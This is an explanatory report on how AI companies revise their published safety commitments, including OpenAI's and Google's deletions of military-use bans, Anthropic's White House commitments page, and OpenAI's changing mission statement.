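# Quiet revisions of AI safety commitments, and how much attention they get compared with their launch

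## What do AI companies promise in public, and what is a quiet revision?

AI companies publish promises about how they will build, test and sell their models. Most are voluntary. The company writes the text, usually hosts it on its own website, and can change it. Companies announce some changes and list what is different. For others, they edit the page and add a note that covers only part of the change, or no note at all. A quiet revision is a substantive change that the company does not identify in its own account of the new text.

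*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies rewrite their safety documents, defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". This broad definition is useful because the promises take very different forms.

### The kinds of commitment

Ethical principles are the most general promises AI companies make. In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles as a web page listing its aims and the applications it would not pursue. A usage policy is more concrete and sets rules for what customers may do with a company's models. OpenAI keeps its usage policies on a live web page, which it rewrote in January 2024. Both companies once banned military uses on these pages and have since deleted the bans.

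Mission statements describe what a company is for. OpenAI (2026) opens a web page on public policy, dated 3 June, with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit must also describe its mission every year in Form 990, the public tax return of American charities. Its first return covers 2016.

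Companies also make pledges to governments. The best-known example is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on its website on 21 May 2024. The page includes a short log of updates.

AI companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which explain how they test their most capable models for severe dangers and what they do about the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a PDF numbered version 3.4. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December.

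Where a company publishes a promise affects how easily anyone can notice a change to it. A live web page shows only its latest wording, so a reader needs a saved copy to compare. A tax return stays on the public record, so a reader can find a change by comparing two years. Numbered PDFs are easy to compare as long as the company keeps the old ones online. The policy page of Anthropic (2026) links to every version back to September 2023, several of them with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows each word added or deleted. But a company can also replace a file and keep its version number (a same-label re-upload), so two people can have different documents with the same name.

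### How a safety framework works

A framework sets capability thresholds, each describing something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The company tests its models to see whether any has reached a threshold or is close to one. If a model has reached one, the company is supposed to add safeguards, and in many cases to halt release or development until they are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability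 Levels" for the same purpose. The first version of Anthropic's policy tied each level of capability to a set of required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned training run. A separate security incident had also prompted these steps, so the threshold does not account for all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, reporting that with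 the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged that Astra had crossed it, but outsiders could hold the company to the published text.

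### The Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The practice spread further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

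Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. In March 2025, an earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The signatories cannot edit the Seoul text on the British government's page, but the thresholds are in the frameworks they wrote to satisfy it, which they can revise. A company that raises its own threshold changes what it promised at Seoul without any change to the Seoul text.

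### Two questions about any change

It helps to ask separately what changed and what the company told readers about it.

Zhu calls a change material if it alters any of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it obliges them, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Any other change is rewording. A material change is a weakening if it leaves the company less bound than before, and this includes removing the commitment outright.

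Small differences in wording can decide whether an edit is material. Under Zhu's rules, if a framework promises tests for dangers "including" a list of items, dropping one item is material because the list guaranteed that the tests would cover it. If the list follows "for example" instead, dropping an item is not material because the general rule stands without it. When an edit loosens a commitment in one respect and tightens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. The flag matters because this convention is biased towards finding weakenings.

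A company can also move a commitment from its main framework to a companion document. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union. Zhu records a moved commitment as relocated and groups it with the weakenings, but whether the company is less bound depends on what the companion document commits it to.

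The other question concerns the revision account, which is whatever the company publishes about what changed, whether that is a changelog (a list of changes that comes with the new version), a version history, a redline or an announcement. Zhu asks whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the account identifies the change. If the account names only the general kind of thing that changed, the change is partially announced. If the account omits the change, the change is silent. Sometimes the company publishes no account.

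Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "Before each release, we will have an outside laboratory test the model." The table shows what could happen to that sentence.

| New wording | Identified | Only the class named | Not mentioned | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker:** "we may have an outside laboratory test the model" | "Outside testing is now optional." | "We have updated our approach to outside testing." | The changelog lists a new chapter on cyberattacks and nothing on testing. | The new text appears at the old address without a note. |
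| **Stronger:** "we will have two outside laboratories test the model" | "We now require two outside laboratories." | "We have updated our approach to outside testing." | The changelog lists only the cyberattack chapter. | The new text appears at the old address without a note. |
| **Reworded:** "before each launch" | "We replaced 'release' with 'launch'." | "Minor edits for style." | The reader misses nothing of substance. | The reader misses nothing of substance. |

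A company could write "We have updated our approach to outside testing" whether it had weakened or strengthened its commitment. A reader who sees that line knows where to look, but still has to find the old and new texts and compare them to learn which happened.

Quiet revisions are the material changes in the last three columns, including those that tighten a rule. A loosened rule is not a quiet revision if the company discloses the change. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic doubled the time allowed between some of its tests and gave both the old and the new figure in its changelog. The columns record what a reader could have learned from the company, not why it left something out, and Zhu says explicitly that silence in this sense implies no motive.

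### Why companies expect to revise

METR found an update clause in all twelve frameworks, while nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI call their frameworks living documents. Google DeepMind's is due for an update at least once a year. Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold if evidence emerged that more capable models were safe. When OpenAI disclosed its training pause in August 2026, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect what it had learned.

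Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks, because they have to write rules for models that do not exist yet and will get some of them wrong. Anthropic has documented several of its own mistakes. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and when one round was three days late, Anthropic reported a breach of the letter of the policy. It later concluded that the schedule pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods, and it moved to six months. The first policy also required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic now describes that as an attempt to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it no longer thinks the abilities it first named call for those safeguards. Anthropic also required a sixfold safety margin between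 current models and the danger point, but then found that nobody could measure such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic has had to revise even its later rules. Version 3.0, from February 2026, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the wording could mean either a doubling of overall progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified it in April. It revised the threshold again in July to settle how it applies when AI tools speed up the work but other factors slow it down, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

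These are the company's own judgements, and outsiders cannot check whether rushing made the three-month tests worse. Anthropic's main lesson from its first year was that its policy needed more flexibility, which is a convenient conclusion for the company the policy binds. But Anthropic published the old rule, the new rule and the reason for each of these changes, so anyone who disagrees can challenge its reasoning.

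A harder objection is that a commitment is hardly a promise if the company that made it can rewrite it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic published the day version 3.0 came out, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also grants that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), encouraged that impression by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

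When a company can revise a commitment, it can probably promise at most to keep the commitment until it revises it, and to make any revision public. The promise to revise publicly gives the commitment its force, because a company that loosens a rule in public faces some consequences. Anthropic makes a promise of this kind in its policy, where it commits to recording the differences between versions in a changelog. That clause has itself changed slightly. Version 2.2 required the company to update the public text before any change took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day the change takes effect.

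### Why an unseen change matters

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. Vague wording also makes changes harder to judge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Readers can compare an explicit limit with the next version, but if both versions say only "acceptable", the company can change its standard without editing the text.

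Most people who consult a framework read only the current text. Zhu argues that an auditor who does this accepts every silent change as part of the baseline. In the example of the invented company, an auditor who arrives after "will" has become "may" finds that no outside laboratory tested the latest model, checks the framework, and correctly reports that the company complied with it.

Published comparisons also go out of date. METR's survey of December 2025 quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic published five newer versions between February and July 2026. Revisions also matter legally, because California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues put the fines at up to $1 million per violation, though they note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer accused of a violation would be judged against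 a document that it wrote and may since have revised.

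## How did OpenAI's and Google's bans on military uses disappear?

The two best-known quiet revisions both concern military work. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In February 2025, Google deleted a promise not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's ban was much broader than Google's, which had always allowed other military work. The two companies also differed greatly in how much they told the public when they made the change.

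### OpenAI's usage policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity that carried a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. On a plain reading, the ban on military activity kept armed forces from using ChatGPT even for paperwork. In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It had kept the ban on weapons but removed the general ban on military use. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions.

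In a note that is still in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI said it made the update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". That was a fair description of much of the rewrite. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a memo for a project that tracks companies' terms of service, listed new rules for developers and for people who offer custom chatbots in OpenAI's store, including a ban on profanity in the chatbots' names. Bai set out to summarise the edit but did not mention that OpenAI had deleted the ban on military uses, and treated the general prohibitions as the old ones, rephrased with more examples.

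The deletion became news two days after the edit, when The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that everyday users could build their own chatbots. Felix described the principle "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp, and declined to say whether it covered all military use. OpenAI still prohibited everyone, including militaries, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach the security of a system.

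In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix gave another reason. OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the update was meant to allow "these discussions". At the World Economic Forum that same day, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said more frankly that OpenAI had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out projects the company considered worthwhile, NBC San Diego reported. A spokesperson said that OpenAI also still banned the use of its tools for communications surveillance.

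Makanju's remark makes it hard to call the edit mere rewording. If the old text amounted to a blanket prohibition and the new text allowed some Pentagon projects, the edit narrowed the ban. In Zhu's classification of revisions, it was both material and a weakening.

### Google's AI Principles

Google made its promise in response to employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. The company became a subcontractor on the project in 2017. The contract was worth less than $10 million, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and at least a dozen resigned. Google then announced that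 it would not renew the contract.

On 7 June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. They included seven objectives and a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue".

Google's pledge left room for military work. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Critics found the pledge weak from the start, as in Kelleher's (2018) *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how anyone would hold Google to it. Google also reserved the right to change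 the list, warning at the end of a PDF edition, *AI Principles*, that "this list may evolve".

Google removed the section on 4 February 2025. It had still been on the page the Thursday before, according to an Internet Archive copy cited in Tiku and De Vynck's Washington Post report, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google's *Our AI Principles* replaced the old text with three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded uses. The table compares each of the four old items with the closest new wording.

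| Google would not pursue (2018) | Closest wording in the new principles |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Google develops AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury | None |
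| Technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None, apart from a general line about promoting privacy and security |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google uses oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |

The first item had always been a cost-benefit test, and Google kept it almost unchanged. It rewrote the fourth, originally a refusal, as a description of process. The only promises it removed were those on weapons and surveillance, which its employees had fought for.

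The same day, Google published *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". They announced that Google was updating its principles around three tenets, but did not mention weapons, surveillance or the deleted list, an omission that Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) also pointed out. When the Post asked about those subjects, a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and referred the reporters to the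 blog post. Tiku and De Vynck recall that Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms on which Google bought DeepMind ruled out military and surveillance uses of its technology.

Accounts differ on who noticed the deletion first. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* credits Bloomberg, which worked from screenshots. Bloomberg Law's version, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), is time-stamped 9 pm UTC on 4 February. The Post made its own comparison the same day, and *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, cites WIRED. None of these reports establishes whether Google published its post before or after reporters began asking questions, which is the main reason the sequence would matter.

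### Does "quiet" fit both cases?

OpenAI's change was silent by Zhu's test, which is based on what a reader could learn from the company's own account, because the note mentions neither the military nor any loosened restriction. OpenAI explained the change within a week, but only after journalists had found the deletion, and the changelog still gives only the original reason.

Google's case is harder to classify. Two senior executives signed the update and defended it at length. Google also added a dated note above Pichai's 2018 post, linking to the new principles, and left the old list underneath. Readers could compare the two texts on Google's websites, whereas a visitor to OpenAI's page in January 2024 saw only the new rules.

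But a reader of Google's post would have learned only that the company had new principles and wanted to support national security. The post gave no hint that Google had dropped a promise about weapons, so the change was partially announced at best. The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons* is half right, because Google publicized the philosophy behind the deletion but not the deletion itself. The company has kept to the general description since. Its 2026 responsibility report refers to principles that "we updated last year to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" (Google, 2026).

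### Can a narrower rule be clearer?

OpenAI's defence of its edit has some merit. A ban on all military use rules out an army clinic drafting letters with a chatbot, as well as defensive cybersecurity research with DARPA. If OpenAI had no objection to such uses, its old text misdescribed its policy. A rule against weapons and injury is at least specific about what the company objects to. OpenAI may not have been enforcing the old ban either, since in 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

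The critics were concerned about enforcement. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy clearly disallowed military use, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much warfare is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support an army's operations as long as nobody used the tools to develop weapons in the narrow sense.

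Suppose an intelligence analyst uses ChatGPT to summarise reports, and the summaries later feed into a list of targets. Someone applying the old rule only had to know who employed the analyst, whereas someone applying the new one has to find out where the summaries went and decide whether writing them counts as harming others. Felix's refusal to say whether the rule covered all military use counts heavily against the claim that it is clear, because outsiders cannot apply a rule when the company that wrote it will not say what it covers.

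A narrower ban can be clear, as Google's 2018 post shows by listing its exclusions beside examples of military work the company meant to continue. OpenAI could have done the same in January 2024 by writing that it allowed defensive cybersecurity work. In 2025, Google dropped those exclusions and left mostly a test of whether benefits outweigh risks. Google makes that judgment itself, so an outsider could hardly prove a breach. EPIC objected that vague language had replaced the old commitments.

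Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that Google's update made sense given how close the technology industry and the military had become. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, saw the deletion of the old list as a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". The old principles had promised respect for international law, which in Irani's view the US government routinely broke.

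Irani has a point about the drafting, since someone could have argued that Maven's software, which labelled objects in video, did not have injury as its "principal purpose". Still, the principles had some effect while Google's managers chose to honour them. The Future of Life Institute records that when Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, it cited concerns about whether the work would fit the principles.

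### OpenAI's military work since 2024

OpenAI publicly announced most of the steps that followed its edit. Its October 2024 statement on national security described its work with DARPA and its plans for more government partnerships. The Future of Life Institute lists the next steps as a December 2024 partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025 that covered warfighting as well as administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million users.

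At the end of that month, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Critics argued that the terms left loopholes for mass surveillance, and OpenAI negotiated additions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), updated on 2 March, quotes new language against domestic surveillance of Americans, which OpenAI said also covers surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI said the Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The change strengthened a restriction, and OpenAI publicised it. But The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders had to take its word for the rest.

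Those limits are now in a contract that the public has never seen, so the public cannot compare versions to find changes. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described in September. The records also showed that the Pentagon had asked for an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), though that request does not establish what OpenAI delivered.

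In July 2026, OpenAI set out its general position in Principles for National Security Partnerships. The document rules out three kinds of use: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. It does not categorically exclude offensive military operations. It also allows work on targeting, though OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate large parts of that work.

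In January 2024, Felix had said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to operate weapons or injure people. The July 2026 principles are considerably looser, so the bigger retreat was the one OpenAI announced openly, as "an evolution in our approach". *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) adds that the principles are consistent with the restrictions in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI's summary of the contract rules out any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no qualification. The principles rule out systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels" of human authorisation, but do not require a human decision on every action.

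What counts as "appropriate" will depend on OpenAI's decisions about individual projects, which it expects to build up into something like case law. OpenAI promises to share those precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations. It also promises to communicate any resulting changes to the principles "directly", but doesn't say to whom. The rules could therefore change in practice through decisions that outsiders never see, while the published text stays the same.

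OpenAI's current usage policy is stricter for ordinary customers. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, and it bans national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some rules. It explained this revision more informatively than the one in 2024. It posted a changelog entry a month before the rules took effect, and both that entry and the summary in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mention the approval requirements for national security work. The page also links to the previous version. Later that month, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a Pentagon veteran was in charge of the company's limits on military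 use.

### Google's military work before and after 2025

Google was doing defence business well before it deleted the list. In 2021, it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Even so, a company that cannot deny a customer service has limited means of keeping a promise about how that customer uses its AI. In 2022, Google also won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

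The deletion therefore wasn't what allowed Google to take military customers, but it removed a public standard that employees and journalists could use to judge each contract. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In April 2026, about 600 employees asked Pichai not to deepen Google's work with the Pentagon. The Maven letter of 2018 had several times as many signatures, and Google backed out of the project that year. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

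Some employees left over the new agreements. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director quit in June. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covered the resignation of research engineer Sofia Liguori. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had opposed the Pentagon deal from inside Google DeepMind, also left. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insists the company's AI principles "haven't changed", but the published text has changed since 2018.

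Google still states a limit, but it is narrower than the one it set in 2018. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute quotes, Google endorsed what it calls a consensus that AI should not be used for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry ...". The 2018 list excluded weapons in general, regardless of oversight, and its rule on surveillance was not limited to domestic or mass programmes.

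### The rest of the industry

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, which grades nine companies, included military use among its indicators for the first time. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. The shift towards military work is well documented, but the claim that all four began with a ban is less certain, because Google's principles only ever excluded weapons and some surveillance.

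Meta fits the description better. Its policy for its Llama models bars "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, it made an exception for US government agencies, defence contractors and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In September 2025, it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the EU. The ban still applies to everyone else. Meta weakened it openly, launching the exception with named partners such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

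Anthropic's case is the least straightforward. The index's record starts with a November 2024 partnership to bring its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and quotes no earlier ban. In June 2025, Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security customers that "refuse less" when they handle classified material. In February 2026, it rejected the Pentagon's demand for a contract that would allow any lawful use, and insisted on limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

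The index's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in their comments on Anthropic. They credited its limits but criticised "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied involvement when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, and the US military was still investigating. The institute warns that its entries on military use range from official contracts to unverified reports that the companies dispute.

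## Which other promises were removed by editing a web page or a filing?

OpenAI and Google had written their own limits on military work, so deleting the text removed the limits. It is harder to tell whether two other edits withdrew a promise. In early 2025, Anthropic took down a passage about commitments it had made to the Biden White House. In November 2025, OpenAI completed a tax return with a much shorter mission statement that no longer mentioned safety. Neither edit changed a safety framework.

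### Anthropic and the White House commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies accepted voluntary commitments proposed by the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, beginning with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws. The companies promised to do this internally and with outsiders, and to cover misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released by mid-2023.

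Anthropic keeps a public page on its voluntary commitments, which listed 72 promises made over 16 months when it launched, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, spotted the deletion, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (6 March 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

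The 2023 text supports Clark's position that the commitments still stood. The companies stated that they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Under that wording, neither a change of president nor an edit to a signatory's website ends the commitments. Anthropic also could not alter the original, which the US National Archives preserves with the rest of the Biden White House site.

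So Anthropic deleted its record of the promise without withdrawing the promise itself. Anyone who used the company's page to find out what it had promised would have missed a commitment to the US government. If Anthropic had later broken that commitment, a critic would have needed a former administration's archived website to show that it existed. Readers also couldn't tell from the edit whether Anthropic was withdrawing from the commitments, and they could easily take a headline about removing "commitments to tackle AI bias" to mean that it was. Clark cleared this up only after the Midas Project had drawn attention to the change.

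Anthropic had restored its mention of the White House commitments by late summer. Its own archived copy of the page, dated 28 August 2025, puts them fourth in a closing list of eight. At the end of most sections, Anthropic also names the commitments that the section relates to. These notes repeatedly cite a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, but never the 2023 White House text. The page shows that Anthropic still acknowledged the White House commitments, but not which of its practices it counted towards them. These are probably much the same practices it counted towards the other commitments, since Anthropic notes that the frameworks overlap considerably.

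The section labels in the version Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026 do not name the 2023 commitments either. That version does link to archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025, which makes later edits easier to trace. But if the company removed a passage and restored it between two copies, the archive would not show the change. Both versions give the date of the last update but do not list what changed.

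### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit has described its mission on nine tax returns, for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, put the wording from each into a version-control system, which marks every edit.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First wording: to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world "build safe AI technology", to spread the benefits widely and to share its plans openly |
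| 2018 | Dropped the lines about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with a goal for OpenAI itself, to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Added "safely", so that the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
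| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The word "safely" therefore appeared in the mission statement on only two returns, those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it had been in every previous filing, but the article's own list of wordings contradicts that. The list also shows six wordings, which means five changes, not the six in the title. Gioino's broader point holds, because the 2024 version was the first not to mention safe AI in any form. OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return and the goal of distributing the benefits widely and evenly, but those changes got less attention than the removal of "safely".

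The return covers 2024, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on 17 November 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation in a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in the business. According to Gioino, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, was the first to notice the new wording. Ebrahim writes in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that he found it while reviewing the form. Willison's comparison appeared on 13 February 2026, and Claims Journal (2026) reprinted Ebrahim's article four days later. By then, the new wording had been on the public record for about three months.

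OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* does not explain the change. Filers must state whether they have made significant changes to their governing documents. OpenAI answered yes, but in the space for details it reported only the new name. The phrase removed from the mission statement still appears in the form's description of the year's work, where OpenAI wrote that it had set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 in recognition of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

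OpenAI has explained the shorter wording, but it did so eleven months before Altman signed the return. In a post on its corporate structure dated 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had rephrased its mission when it took on investors in 2019, and had planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. It said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

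The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, gives the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 tax return, also without "safely". Until that return, OpenAI had for years used a longer mission on its tax forms than on its website, and it added "safely" to the longer version well after it had adopted the shorter one.

OpenAI had been using the same sentence since 2018, so copying it onto a form did not require a change in attitude. That weakens the most alarming reading of the edit, which is that OpenAI abandoned safety as an aim when it restructured. Ebrahim takes the changes as an explicit signal that the company now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The timing and the pressure from investors are consistent with Ebrahim's view. Gioino notes that $6.6 billion of funding from late 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not restructured.

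In the Charter, though, the sentence after the mission is a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI copied the mission onto the tax return without that sentence or anything like it.

### What a mission statement binds a company to

Willison points out that the mission line on the return has some legal weight because the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption. But "safely benefits humanity" sets no test or threshold and requires no particular action, so it is hard to think of a model release that would plainly have breached it.

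The legal arrangements around the mission matter more. On the 2024 return, OpenAI stated that its related organisations were "legally bound" to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that it required its for-profit subsidiaries to put their charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits. If directors have a duty to pursue the mission, its content determines what anyone can hold them to. Neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now refers to safety, so Ebrahim's main worry is that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

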